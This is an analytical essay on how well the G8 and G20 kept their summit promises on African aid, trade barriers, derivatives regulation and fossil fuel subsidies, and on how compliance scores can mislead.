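The G8 leaders declared, "We have agreed to double aid for Africa by 2010," in a summary quoted in the G8 Research Group's *Official Development Assistance* (2006). Aid for all developing countries would rise "by around $50 billion per year by 2010", with at least half of the increase going to Africa. The leaders meant that annual aid in 2010 would be $50 billion higher than in 2004. Van Berkum (2008), in *Are the G8 Members Keeping Their ODA Commitments?*, misread this as a rise of $50 billion every year. According to an OECD release carried by the press-release service lifePR, aid was to rise from $80 billion to $130 billion, both at 2004 prices.

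The $50 billion was the OECD's estimate of what separate pledges by the G8 and other donors would add up to. No single government was responsible for the total, and much of it wasn't new. Oxfam (2005) calculated that G8 commitments from the year before the summit accounted for only $16 billion of the rise, which the OECD then put at $48 billion. Members had their own targets, which differed in kind:

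| Member | Main target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Double aid to Africa between 2003–04 and 2008–09 | Met, on the government's baseline |
| France | 0.5% of national income in 2007, 0.7% in 2012 | Missed the first target (0.39%); reached 0.50% in 2010 |
| Germany | 0.51% of national income in 2010 | Missed (0.38%) |
| Italy | 0.51% of national income in 2010 | Missed (0.15%) |
| Japan | Double aid to Africa in three years | Met in 2008 |
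| Russia | Cancel $11.3 billion of African debt | Substantial progress by 2009 |
| United Kingdom | Double its direct spending in Africa between 2003–04 and 2007–08 | Met |
| United States | Double aid to sub-Saharan Africa between 2004 and 2010 | Met in 2009 |
| European Union | Members' combined aid at 0.56% of national income in 2010 | Missed (about 0.46%) |

The 2010 percentages come from the OECD's first count (OECD, 2011), and the EU figure is calculated from the OECD's data for individual donors. KFF's *OECD Nations Gave More Foreign Aid In 2010 Than Ever Before* quotes the OECD's finding that the United States reached its goal a year early. Some members had further targets, such as Japan's promise of $10 billion in extra aid over five years.

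Every member that missed its main target had promised to give a share of national income as aid. The members that met theirs had promised to double spending on Africa, in some cases from a low base. Canada's base was disputed. The government started from the CAD1.05 billion it had actually spent and declared success at CAD2.1 billion. Paul Martin, the prime minister who made the promise, argued that the base was CAD1.4 billion and the target therefore CAD2.8 billion, which would leave Canada a quarter short.

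### What donors delivered

Devex, a development news outlet, reported the OECD's total for 2010 as $128.7 billion. The OECD's *Development Assistance Increasing* (2005), published on the last day of the summit, put the total for 2004 at $78.7 billion. The difference is $50 billion, so a reader who ignored inflation and exchange rates would conclude that donors had kept their promise exactly.

Donors missed the Gleneagles aid target of $130 billion, which was worth roughly $150 billion in 2010 dollars. At 2004 prices, aid rose by only about $30 billion, or about 61% of the promised increase, and the OECD put the shortfall at $19 billion or more.

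Africa did worse, receiving $11 billion of the promised $25 billion, or 44%, according to OECD figures reported by The Hindu. *G8’s Africa pledge delivered ‘historic results’ for world’s poorest, DATA Report says* (2010), from the campaign group ONE, predicted that the G7 would deliver 61% of what it had pledged to sub-Saharan Africa. The two percentages are compatible because ONE measured the G7 countries against their own pledges, while the OECD counted all donors against the full $25 billion.

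Little of the shortfall came directly from the financial crisis. The OECD attributed only a little over $1 billion of it to lower national incomes, and that figure covers just the automatic fall in targets set as a share of income. The recession also strained budgets and may have made governments less willing to provide the rest of the promised aid. But France had missed its 2007 target before the worst of the crisis. In February 2010, when the OECD was forecasting a gap of $21 billion, the head of its data unit said the main reason was that donors had not budgeted what they had promised, according to KFF.

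An increase of $30 billion a year is still large, but it is harder to tell whether Gleneagles caused it. If Oxfam was right that $16 billion of the expected $48 billion was new, then about $32 billion would have come from earlier pledges and other donors, which is close to the total increase that all donors delivered.

### The yearly scores

The G8 Research Group's Toronto analysts scored the aid promise after the 2005 summit and renewed versions of it after later summits. The 2007 and 2008 scores are from those years' editions of *Africa*, the group's chapter on aid to Africa. The 2009 scores are from Davidson, Logarajah and colleagues (2010), in *2009 L’Aquila G8 Summit Final Compliance Report*.

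| Member | 2005 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | Average | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 100% | Met |
| United Kingdom | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 100% | Met |
| Germany | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 88% | Missed |
| United States | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 88% | Met |
| Russia | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 75% | Progress |
| Japan | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 63% | Met |
| France | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 38% | Missed |
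| European Union | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 38% | Missed |
| Italy | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 13% | Missed |
| **All members** | **61%** | **72%** | **67%** | **67%** | **67%** | |

The published average for 2008 is +0.44, or 72%, but the nine scores beside it add up to 3, which gives +0.33, or 67%.

The scores ranked donors quite well. The three lowest scorers all missed their targets, and Germany was the only high scorer to miss its target. But the scores were a poor guide to whether the G8 would reach its collective goal. The average of 67% was below the 77% that Dobson (2026) reports for development commitments generally in *G7 performance on development*, but it gave little reason to expect that Africa would get less than half of the promised increase.

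The scores also changed a lot within a single year. In the G8 Research Group's *2008 Interim Compliance Report*, every member except Germany scored −1, but five of those eight members scored +1 in the final report a few months later. The average for 2009 was 44% in the interim edition, the group's *Africa* (2010), and later rose to 67%. Steady progress towards a six-year target would be unlikely to produce such large changes.

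### How a high scorer can miss the target

Germany had the widest gap between score and result. Its 2006 budget put aid at 0.35% of national income, 0.16 percentage points short of its target. By 2010, aid had risen by 0.03 points. The analysts still gave Germany full marks after three of the four summits because aid was growing, which was mostly what they checked.

The 2008 scoring rule shows how this happens. A member earned +1 if its total aid rose by more than 5% above inflation in a year. Growth of 5% a year compounds to 34% over six years, but doubling aid to Africa required 100%. If every donor had barely exceeded the threshold each year, all would have received perfect scores, but total aid would have reached only about $107 billion at 2004 prices. That is $23 billion short of the target, a larger shortfall than the actual one.

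Each year's test also started from the previous year's aid, so a donor that fell behind never had to catch up. The United Nations' *Official Development Assistance for Africa* (2010) calculated that the Africa promise required $61.5 billion in 2010, in 2009 dollars. Donors had given $43.9 billion in 2009, so they would have needed to raise aid by 40% in one year. Five members received +1 for the period that included the first half of 2010.

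Analysts also gave credit for plans. Canada scored +1 for 2007 although its aid to Africa fell by 9% that year, partly because the government had announced more for 2008. The analysts noted that fluctuating payments to international organisations had caused most of the drop. That is a fair reason for leniency in one year, but Africa still received less Canadian aid.

Debt relief distorts the aid figures for the early years. The OECD counts cancelled debt as aid, and in 2005 it expected up to $15 billion of relief for Iraq alone. This made aid in the first year after Gleneagles look higher than donors' regular budgets justified. Total aid then fell by 8.4% in real terms in 2007.

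### Two rules for multi-year money

The Global Governance Program now has two conflicting rules for dividing a long financial promise into yearly requirements. In its guidance on timetables, it tells analysts to split the total equally. If members promise in 2020 to mobilise $100 billion by 2025, they should raise $20 billion each year. But in its guidance on multi-year financial commitments, it rejects a "simple linear model". For a promise to double aid in six years, for example, it expects aid to grow by about 12.5% a year after inflation.

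The second rule follows from compound growth. To double in six years, aid must grow each year by a factor of 2^(1/6), or 1.122, so the exact rate is 12.2%. Equal shares would instead add a sixth of the starting amount, or 16.7%, every year. For aid to Africa, starting from about $25 billion in 2004, the two rules and the 5% bar from 2008 would require these amounts:

| Year | Equal shares | Steady growth of 12.2% | Growth of 5% |
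|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | $29.2bn | $28.1bn | $26.3bn |
| 2006 | $33.3bn | $31.5bn | $27.6bn |
| 2007 | $37.5bn | $35.4bn | $28.9bn |
| 2008 | $41.7bn | $39.7bn | $30.4bn |
| 2009 | $45.8bn | $44.5bn | $31.9bn |
| 2010 | $50.0bn | $50.0bn | $33.5bn |

Aid of $36 billion in 2007 would be on schedule under steady growth but behind under equal shares. By the last year the problem reverses, because a donor that had followed the equal-shares path exactly would need to raise aid by only 9.1%, which is below 12.5%. To allow for this, the program lets analysts award +1 for a smaller increase if earlier increases were much larger than expected.

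The program's examples of the steady-growth rule include a fixed sum, a G8 promise to raise up to $20 billion through 2012 for securing weapons materials. The program therefore doesn't separate the two rules by using equal shares for fixed sums and steady growth for rises in the yearly level.

The case for steady growth is that many governments plan budgets in percentage increases. Choosing between the two rules matters much less than choosing either over the 5% bar, which would leave aid $16.5 billion short by 2010. In 2008, German aid to Africa rose by 10%, Canadian aid by 9% and British aid to sub-Saharan Africa by 3%. All three countries earned +1, although none of these increases reached 12.5%. Canada and the United Kingdom could at least point to national targets they had already met.

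The program also has a looser test, which a member passes if it has made progress and can still feasibly reach the goal. This allows for donors that pay unevenly or all at once. That is reasonable for a single large payment, but for most of a six-year period, almost any government could in theory still catch up. A stricter test would recalculate each year how fast aid must grow from its current level to reach the target. Donors that fell behind would then need faster growth each year to pass, and the scores would have given warning of the shortfall.

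A similar conflict arises over how much each member owes when a promise names only a collective sum. In one passage the program bases fair shares on gross domestic product, and in another it prefers government revenue. On its figures for 2007, the United States would owe 46% of a G8 total based on GDP and 26% based on revenue. The national targets set at Gleneagles avoided this problem, but they let some members promise much less than others.

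### The G8's reports on itself

With donors behind schedule, G8 leaders agreed at their 2009 summit in L'Aquila, Italy, that their officials should report on the group's development promises. The first full report came out at the Muskoka summit in Canada in June 2010. That was too early to judge whether donors had kept the Gleneagles promise, because the OECD didn't publish its first figures for 2010 until April 2011.

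At their 2011 summit, in a passage that the Global Governance Program quotes, the leaders wrote that G8 aid had risen from $82.55 billion in 2009 to $89.25 billion in 2010 "despite the worldwide economic crisis". They also admitted that "all commitments have not been met in full" and said they would strive to maintain their efforts.

The admission matters because governments seldom concede in a communiqué that they have broken a promise. But the passage doesn't give the size of the shortfall or name the members responsible. It compares 2010 with 2009 rather than with 2004, and it uses current dollars, which make the increase since Gleneagles look much larger than it was. The reference to the crisis could also lead readers to blame the recession for a gap that the OECD attributed mostly to donors' budgets.

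The Global Governance Program interprets the pledge to maintain efforts as requiring each member to raise aid by another 8.1%, the same percentage as the year before. If Germany had done so while its national income stayed the same, its aid would have risen from 0.38% of income to 0.41%. It would have received the top score while still being far below the 0.51% it had promised for 2010.

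## The G20 promise of 2008 not to raise trade barriers

Unlike the Gleneagles donors, who promised to spend more, the G20 leaders promised at their first summit, in Washington in November 2008, not to raise trade barriers. World trade was shrinking faster than at any time since the Great Depression of the 1930s, when governments had raised tariffs against one another. In the *Declaration of the Summit on Financial Markets and the World Economy* (2008), the leaders pledged to "refrain from raising new barriers to investment or to trade" for the next 12 months. They also ruled out new export restrictions and any export promotion that broke World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. Trade officials call such a promise a standstill.

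The promise's reference to WTO rules applies only to export promotion. Those rules let governments raise many tariffs up to agreed ceilings and put anti-dumping duties on goods that foreign firms sell at unfairly low prices, but doing either would still break the promise. It is less clear whether the promise covers subsidies. Subsidizing a struggling domestic factory can hurt foreign competitors as much as a tariff does, but a subsidy isn't obviously a "barrier".

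### Ten years of renewals

The leaders repeatedly extended the standstill and added a second promise, called rollback, to undo the barriers they had raised. *G20 Trade Governance, 2008-2018* (Filipiuk, 2019) and *2016 G20 Hangzhou Summit Interim Compliance Report* (Scott, Wang and colleagues, 2017) trace the main steps.

| Summit | Promise |
|---|---|
| Washington, 2008 | No new barriers for 12 months |
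| London, 2009 | Extended |
| Toronto, 2010 | Extended to the end of 2013, with a promise to rectify new measures |
| Los Cabos, 2012 | Extended to the end of 2014 |
| St Petersburg, 2013 | Extended to the end of 2016 |
| Hangzhou, 2016 | Standstill and rollback extended to the end of 2018 |
| Buenos Aires, 2018 | No mention of protectionism |

Before the St Petersburg summit, China opposed extending the promise, arguing that the G20 should concentrate on making the WTO work. The leaders extended it anyway. At Buenos Aires, the United States objected to any wording on protectionism, and the leaders left it out for the first time. The five trade commitments they made there focused on WTO reform, according to the Global Solutions Initiative, a policy network that advises the G20. The Hangzhou extension ran out a month later.

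### Three ways to measure it

The Toronto analysts scored standstill (raising no new barriers) and rollback (removing some old ones) together. For the Hangzhou promise, a member earned +1 for doing both, 0 for doing only one, and −1 for doing neither. Seven members earned +1, twelve got 0 and Saudi Arabia got −1, which gives an average of +0.30, or 65%. Under this rule, a government that raises no barriers and removes none scores 50%, the same as one that raises ten and removes one.

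By the 2019 Osaka summit, the leaders were promising only to "strive" to keep their markets open. Lopez and Popova (2020) scored this promise by almost the same rule in *2019 G20 Osaka Summit Interim Compliance Report*. Argentina got 0 because it added 607 products to a list of imports that need special licences but also cut some duties. Australia also got 0, after it required permits for cut flowers from three countries but offered temporary duty refunds on pandemic supplies. The United States, Japan and South Korea got −1. The average was −0.12, which Lopez and Popova give as 41%, although the usual formula gives 44%.

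The broader trade scores are a poor guide to compliance with the standstill because they also cover other trade promises. Kirton (2026), in *G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance*, puts the G20's average for trade and investment at 67%. Filipiuk's trade scores fall from 75% after London to 33% after St Petersburg, then rise to 83% after Hangzhou, partly because of promises other than the standstill. Two of these, one on aid for trade and one on investment policy, scored 95%, according to the Global Solutions Initiative.

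Scores varied even within the original promise. Its clause on export restrictions scored 90% (+0.80), while Filipiuk's average for the three Washington trade promises that were scored is +0.27. If the export clause is one of those three, the other two averaged about 0, or 50%.

The WTO monitors G20 trade policy at the leaders' request, but it doesn't score governments or judge whether a measure is justified or legal. Its *Report on G20 Trade Measures* (2025) sorts measures on goods into three groups: those that make trade easier, trade remedies such as anti-dumping duties, and "other" measures. The last group is the closest to a list of new barriers, though it includes some measures with ambiguous effects. The WTO also estimates the yearly value of trade in the affected products. Governments can correct their own entries before publication.

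Global Trade Alert, an independent monitoring project, counts any government action that harms foreign commercial interests, whether or not it benefits the country that takes it. These actions include bailouts, wage subsidies and export credits.

| | Toronto | WTO | Global Trade Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | One mark per member | Measures, and the trade they cover | Harmful measures |
| Anti-dumping duties | No separate rule | Listed separately | Counted |
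| Subsidies | Within the definition | Thin coverage | Counted |
| A result | 65% for the Hangzhou promise | 1,583 restrictions by May 2016, of which governments had removed 387 | 1,527 harmful measures by August 2013, 89% still in place |

The WTO figures in the last row are from Scott and colleagues, and those of Global Trade Alert from VoxEU (2013), an economics website.

### Why the numbers disagree

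Subsidies account for much of the gap. G20 governments had introduced 6,842 harmful measures since the Washington summit, according to a later count published by the Global Solutions Initiative. Only about 2,300 of these (34%) were traditional import and export restrictions, a number much closer to the official total. More than 3,200 involved state aid, and less than 3% of that aid went to the financial sector, so bank rescues don't explain the gap.

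The estimated share of trade affected also depends heavily on which measures are counted. T20 Argentina, a group of think tanks that advised the G20's 2018 presidency, estimated that over 80% of G20 goods exports were competing against distortions introduced since November 2008. The figure falls to 30% if measures that favour exports are left out. It also accused the G20 of "neutering" the official monitoring. The WTO itself says outside sources cover support measures more fully.

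Late reporting also distorts the record, because researchers have had more time to find older measures. By August 2013, Global Trade Alert had found 345 harmful G20 measures from 2009 and 335 from 2012, but it had found only 273 of the 2009 measures by August 2010. Compared at the same stage, the count rose 23% from 2009 to 2012 rather than falling slightly.

This problem is worse for the Toronto scores. The Hangzhou interim report covers just over five months, and its analysts found no new protectionist measures by Argentina, Brazil or any of the seven members with full marks. The Global Solutions Initiative's figures suggest that G20 governments introduce 200 to 250 harmful measures a quarter, or 10 to 12 per member on average. Some members surely introduce far fewer than others, and the Toronto analysts may have applied a narrower definition in practice. Even so, several of these members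 had probably introduced measures that the analysts had not found by February 2017.

Most summit promises commit governments to act, and an analyst who finds no evidence of action gives a score of −1. With a standstill, a promise not to raise trade barriers, finding no evidence of new barriers counts in the government's favour, so thin evidence raises the score instead of lowering it.

### Did members break the promise from the start?

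Almost all G20 members broke the promise, if it is read literally. Filipiuk, citing the economists Elisa Gamberoni and Richard Newfarmer, reports that 17 of the 20 had done so within a few months, with about 47 measures restricting trade. Members continued to restrict trade after renewing the promise. Insurance Journal (2011) quotes a joint report by the WTO and two other international organisations, which found more new trade restrictions in the six months to April 2011 than in any earlier period of that length. The new restrictions included 30 on exports.

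These counts show that governments broke the promise, but they might have raised even more barriers without it. To test this, VoxEU's analysis of Global Trade Alert data compares the G20 with the ten next-largest trading nations, which went through the same crisis without making such a high-profile promise. The comparison uses six measures:

- the share of trade-related policy changes since November 2008 that harmed foreigners
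- the same share since the 2012 summit
- the share of harmful measures still in place
- the share of product categories that harmful measures had ever affected
- the share of product categories still affected
- the share of harmful measures that were "murky", meaning types that WTO rules control less tightly than tariffs

The G20 did worse on the first five and better only on the last. Murky measures made up about half of its total, compared with nearly two-thirds for the other ten.

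This comparison is useful evidence against a large effect, but a weak test. The G20 average is weighted by trade, so a few large economies dominate it. Large economies also have more industries to protect and more money for subsidies, so they might have been more protectionist than mid-sized ones before 2008 too, and the comparison has no earlier baseline to rule this out. A better test would compare how much each group's behaviour changed after November 2008. The promise might also have restrained countries outside the G20, which would hide some of its effect.

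### Did it prevent a repeat of the 1930s?

Filipiuk takes the more favourable view that the G20's early trade strategy worked "well enough" to prevent a protectionist spiral, but she concedes there is no conclusive proof that the G20 caused the recovery in trade. The *G20@20 Review Final Report* (2025), from South Africa's G20 presidency, similarly credits swift G20 action with keeping the financial crisis from becoming a deeper downturn. Its examples from that crisis are coordinated fiscal stimulus and a new financial stability board, not the trade promise.

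The best evidence for this view is that the breaches were modest. Most members broke the promise, but no general tariff war followed. In October 2024, almost sixteen years after the promise, the import restrictions recorded by the WTO since 2009 and still in force covered 12.9% of G20 imports.

It is harder to say why, because existing WTO rules are an obvious rival explanation to the promise. They were binding law and covered both the G20 and most other traders. Governments avoiding illegal tariffs would probably turn to less regulated measures, and about half of the G20's harmful measures were of that kind. The VoxEU analysis, which is scathing about the G20, also concludes that the WTO looks more effective. The promise may have helped by reassuring governments that others would hold back, but none of these studies isolates that effect.

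### The tariffs of 2025 and 2026

Harmful measures by G20 members were still down by about 2% in 2024, according to Global Trade Alert's *G20 Trade Policy Factbook* (2024). But from early 2025, the United States raised tariffs on most of its trading partners, citing national security and economic emergency. By the end of August, it was charging 50% on most imports from Brazil and on a broad range of goods from India, both G20 members. In October, China began requiring licences to export technologies related to rare earths, metals used in many electronic products.

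New import measures in the year to mid-October 2025 covered $2.6 trillion of G20 trade, up from $598 billion a year earlier. The WTO's *Trade-facilitating measures help offset rise in new G20 trade restrictions* (2026) counts 206 new restrictive measures in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. New export measures covered 4.8% of G20 exports, up from 0.9% in 2025. Governments also introduced 282 measures to make trade easier, many of them temporary responses to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz.

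The accumulated import restrictions covered 22.0% of G20 imports in October 2025 and 29.6% in June 2026. Much of that increase seems to come from a change in the calculation. The value of the imports covered rose only from $4.0 trillion to $4.5 trillion, while the total for G20 imports, as implied by the percentages, fell from about $18 trillion to $15 trillion. With the earlier total, the June figure would be about 25%, still nearly double the 2024 level.

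The standstill had lapsed six years before these tariffs, but that doesn't show that its lapse caused them. Washington had objected to the wording in 2018 because it already wanted more freedom on trade policy. No standstill was in force in 2025, yet the WTO observed that governments mostly sought negotiated solutions instead of retaliating. The European Union, Japan, South Korea, Indonesia and the United Kingdom reached trade deals or frameworks with the United States. This is slight evidence against the idea that only the promise had prevented a spiral of retaliation.

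### Promises of restraint

Every G20 economy would probably do better if all kept their markets open than if all closed them. But each government can win support at home by protecting an industry, and it has more reason to do so if it expects others to do the same. *Trade and the G-20 Financial Summit* (2008), a Brookings commentary published two days after the summit, described the leaders as promising that individually they would not give in to temptation. Some AI companies made a similar kind of promise in 2024, when they said they would hold back models that were too dangerous.

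A promise not to raise trade barriers is easy to break, because a single new barrier is enough. If each of 20 members had an independent 90% chance of keeping the promise for a year, the chance that all 20 would keep it is 0.9^20, or about 12%. In practice, breaches aren't independent, because one member's breach makes others more likely. Some governments told the WTO that they had imposed restrictions in response to their partners' actions.

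The size of the breach therefore matters greatly to a forecaster. In November 2008, a forecaster would have been right to be nearly certain that at least one member would raise a barrier within a year, and to give a low probability to new barriers covering a tenth of G20 imports. New barriers did not reach that level until 2025, and a forecaster who had relied on the sixteen quiet years before then would have missed it.

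## Two G20 promises made in Pittsburgh in 2009: derivatives and fossil fuel subsidies

At their Pittsburgh summit in September 2009, the G20 leaders promised to regulate the private market in derivatives and to phase out inefficient fossil fuel subsidies. In *The G20 Pittsburgh Summit Commitments*, Kokotsis counted 128 commitments in the leaders' statement. By 2022, the main financial centres had most of the derivatives rules in force, but worldwide subsidies for using fossil fuels had reached a record. The same leaders made both promises on the same day, so the forum and the date cannot explain the difference.

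A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a currency or a company's debt. An airline might use one to fix the price of next year's fuel. When two parties agree a derivative privately instead of on an exchange, they trade "over the counter" (OTC). Before 2008, regulators could not see who owed what to whom in this market. In September 2008 the US government had to rescue the insurer AIG, which had sold other firms far more protection against defaults than it could pay for.

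Fossil fuel subsidies are government measures that make coal, oil or gas cheaper to use or more profitable to produce. For example, some governments keep the price of petrol below the cost of supplying it, and others give drilling companies tax breaks.

### What the leaders promised

| | Derivatives | Fossil fuel subsidies |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | "should" | "commit to" |
| Action | Report, clear and trade contracts in set ways; raise capital requirements | "Rationalize and phase out" |
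| Scope | All OTC contracts for reporting; "standardized" ones for clearing and trading | "Inefficient" subsidies that encourage wasteful consumption |
| Deadline | End of 2012 for clearing and trading | "Over the medium term" |
| Monitoring | Financial Stability Board | Reports by members' own ministers |

By Toronto's rules, the subsidy promise has the stronger verb. But the derivatives promise was much more exact about what governments had to do:

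- **Reporting.** Firms must report their contracts to a trade repository, a database that regulators can consult.
- **Clearing.** Standardized contracts must go through a central counterparty, a firm that becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. It collects collateral, called margin, from both sides, and uses it to cover the losses if one of them defaults.
- **Platform trading.** Standardized contracts must trade on exchanges or electronic platforms "where appropriate", which makes prices visible to more people.
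- **Capital.** Banks must hold more capital against contracts that do not go through a central counterparty, so that they can absorb losses.

At Cannes in 2011, the leaders added minimum margin requirements for uncleared contracts. The derivatives promise also had loose terms. The leaders did not define "standardized" or say when platform trading was appropriate. They left those questions to regulators, who had to answer them to write any rules, but no one had a similar need to define an "inefficient" subsidy.

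### The 2012 deadline and the years after it

Hamilton (2012), in *G-20 Calls for Globally Consistent Regulation of OTC Derivatives*, reported that the leaders reaffirmed the deadline at their Los Cabos summit, six months before it fell. The deadline was already at risk by then. WatersTechnology's *FSB Sees Some Progress in OTC Reform* reported that some governments were waiting for the European Union, Japan and the United States to finish their rules before writing their own.

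Of those three, only Japan required any clearing by the end of 2012. The first US requirement took effect in March 2013 and the first European one in June 2016. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has 24 member jurisdictions, and seven still had no framework for clearing in mid-2017. At least 14 of the 24 therefore missed the deadline for clearing: those seven, the United States, and the six members then in the EU.

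They did much better later. The table below shows how many members had rules in force, according to the FSB's progress reports. The final column comes from *OTC Derivatives Market Reforms* (2022), and the earlier figures come from the 2017, 2020 and 2021 editions.

| Requirement | Earlier count | 2022 count | Share of members, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade reporting | 19 (2017) | 23 | 96% |
| Higher capital, final rules | 8 (2020) | 18 | 75% |
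| Central clearing | 17 (2017) | 17 | 71% |
| Margin for uncleared contracts | 14 (2017) | 16 | 67% |
| Platform trading | 13 (2018) | 13 | 54% |

The FSB's measure is stricter than Toronto's because the FSB gives its top rating for derivatives only when requirements in force cover more than 90% of the relevant transactions.

The shares would be higher if the FSB weighted members by the size of their markets. The FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025) called the reforms "largely complete" because the members without the rules account for little of the world's derivatives trading. A forecaster looking for independent cases would get lower shares, because France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain are separate FSB members but apply the same EU rules. Counting those five as one leaves 20 rulebooks, of which 13 (65%) require clearing and nine (45%) require platform trading.

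Governments were also too optimistic about their own progress. In mid-2017, 23 members expected to have trade reporting rules in force by that autumn. More than a year later, FSB (2018) counted only 21, and the FSB's count did not reach 23 until 2019. The rules were about two years late, even though governments had already planned them and, in many cases, largely drafted them.

After that, progress nearly stopped. In the five years before the 2025 review, no other member adopted comprehensive trade reporting, and the FSB recorded only one increase for clearing or platform trading. In March 2026, the FSB announced that the next phase of its review would look for the causes of a wider slowdown in carrying out G20 financial reforms (FSB 2026).

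The rules changed the market, though not in every way the leaders intended. Central clearing grew considerably. The FSB's annual report, FSB (2026), summarises a review by two standard-setting bodies, which found that firms exchange much more margin on uncleared contracts than in 2012. The reporting requirement has the highest score in the table because almost every member makes firms report their trades. But it may be the furthest from achieving its purpose, because legal barriers still stop authorities from sharing much of the data, especially across borders.

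### How the Financial Stability Board monitors its members

The G20 set up the FSB in April 2009, five months before Pittsburgh. It brings together finance ministries, central banks, regulators and the international bodies that set financial standards. Its decisions are not legally binding, so it relies on members agreeing to recommendations by consensus and then having to account for what they did about them.

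On derivatives, they had to do so often. The FSB's *Making Derivatives Markets Safer* lists 17 progress reports from 2011 to 2022, which for many years came out twice a year. Officials from other FSB members also examine each member's rules in peer reviews, which the FSB's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms* describes as "an obligation of membership". Seven country reviews have covered derivatives, including those of the United States and the United Kingdom in 2013 and Indonesia in 2021, and a 2015 review compared trade reporting across members.

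This is probably as much scrutiny as any G20 promise has received, but its effect on reluctant governments looks small. In 2017, 14 members had margin rules in force. The FSB told the other ten to act urgently, according to Mondo Visione's *FSB Reports on Reforms to OTC Derivatives Markets* (2017). Five years later, two had. Progress reports may have had little effect on some of the other eight because those governments judged their markets too small to justify the cost.

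Scrutiny has also become less frequent. After its 2022 report on derivatives, the FSB planned the next full one for 2026. The slowdown in new rules started before this gap, so the gap did not cause it.

### "Inefficient" and "medium term"

For subsidies, the leaders asked their energy and finance ministers to draw up national strategies and timetables. Each government decided for itself which of its subsidies were inefficient. Several, including Japan, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom, told the 2010 Toronto summit that they had none.

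The British answer depends heavily on how the UK defines a subsidy. The UK has generally counted a measure as a fossil fuel subsidy only if it pushes the consumer price below the world market price. By this test, neither a tax break for a North Sea oil company nor a reduced tax rate on household heating is a subsidy. The test has an economic rationale, because a tax break that leaves fuel expensive does not obviously encourage waste. But it also excludes nearly everything that a rich country's government does to support fossil fuels.

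The United States, by contrast, listed 12 tax preferences for producers of coal, oil and gas, and Congress did not repeal them. The two governments differed mainly in how candid they were, but a reader of their submissions would conclude that the United States had broken its promise and the United Kingdom had kept it.

"Medium term" was even harder to check. In economic policy it usually means about three to five years, which would have made the deadline 2014 at the latest. But the leaders never set a date, so the promise could not formally become overdue. At New Delhi in 2023, fourteen years later, they promised to increase their efforts to carry out the Pittsburgh commitment, still "over the medium term". The trade standstill, by contrast, had an expiry date that forced leaders to decide whether to renew it.

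In 2016, G7 leaders restated their commitment to eliminating inefficient fossil fuel subsidies and added a date, encouraging all countries to do so by 2025. They did not define "inefficient", so a government that listed none of its subsidies as inefficient had nothing to eliminate. In July 2025, the United States expanded a tax credit for advanced manufacturing to cover coal used in steelmaking.

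### Peer reviews by volunteers

The G20 also has peer reviews of subsidies, but governments volunteer for them, in pairs. China and the United States published the first reviews in 2016, followed by Germany and Mexico in 2017 and Indonesia and Italy in 2019. Six of the G20's 19 member countries therefore took part in the first ten years after Pittsburgh.

The government under review first writes a report on its own subsidies, listing the ones it considers inefficient. A panel of officials from other countries and international organisations then comments on the report, with the OECD coordinating. The panel can question the government's list, but it cannot add to it or set a date for ending any subsidy.

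The reviews were still useful because governments published details of measures that had been hard to find and explained why they kept them. But the governments that volunteer are likely to be those with the least to hide or with reforms they want to show. The FSB's reviews avoid this problem by covering members that would not have volunteered.

### Why the subsidy totals differ

The International Energy Agency (IEA), the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the OECD publish the best-known estimates of fossil fuel subsidies. The IEA advises governments on energy policy, and the IMF lends to countries in financial trouble and monitors their economies.

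| | What it counts | Estimates |
|---|---|---|
| IEA | Prices to consumers below the cost of supply, worldwide | $558bn in 2008; $312bn in 2009; about $180bn in 2020; over $1tn in 2022; about $620bn in 2023 |
| OECD | Tax breaks and government spending for producers and consumers, in the G20 | $147bn in 2020; $190bn in 2021 |
| IMF | Prices below supply cost, plus pollution damage and taxes that prices leave out, worldwide | $5.9tn in 2020; $7.0tn in 2022 |

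These are the figures as each organisation first published them, and later revisions have changed some of them.

The IEA uses a method called the price gap:

subsidy = (cost of supply − price paid) × quantity used

Suppose petrol costs $1.00 a litre to supply, a government fixes the price at $0.60, and drivers use 10 billion litres a year. The subsidy is $0.40 × 10 billion, or $4 billion. Without any change in policy, the subsidy rises to $7 billion if the world oil price pushes the supply cost up to $1.30, and disappears if the cost drops to $0.60.

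Changes in fuel prices explain most of the movement in the IEA's series on fossil fuel subsidies. The total fell by 44% from 2008 to 2009, as oil prices collapsed and before anyone could have acted on the Pittsburgh promise. It reached its low in 2020, when the pandemic cut both fuel prices and fuel use, and its peak in 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed prices up. The total also includes countries outside the G20 with large subsidies, such as Iran. For both reasons, it can't show whether G20 governments kept their promise.

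The OECD adds up individual measures, so its figures reflect government decisions more closely. But it measures each tax break against the country's own normal tax rate. A country that taxes diesel heavily but exempts farmers therefore counts as having a subsidy, while a country that barely taxes diesel may have none.

The IMF's totals are so much larger because they include the harm from air pollution and climate change that fuel prices don't cover. If a litre of petrol costs $1.00 to supply, sells for $1.00 and does $0.50 of damage, the IEA counts no subsidy and the IMF counts $0.50. Only $1.3 trillion of the IMF's $7.0 trillion for 2022 came from fuel selling for less than it cost to supply. That is not far from the IEA's figure for the same year, so the two organisations mostly disagree about what counts as a subsidy.

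Damage that fuel prices leave out is a serious economic problem, but the leaders in Pittsburgh probably did not think they were promising to tax it. The IEA and OECD figures fit the ordinary meaning of their pledge more closely.

### Reforms and reversals

Some G20 governments did cut subsidies substantially. India stopped controlling petrol prices in 2010 and diesel prices in 2014. Indonesia ended most of its petrol subsidy in January 2015 and fixed the diesel subsidy at 1,000 rupiah a litre. Mexico raised fuel prices in steps and then deregulated them in 2017, despite widespread protests. Saudi Arabia raised domestic energy prices sharply in 2016 and again in 2018.

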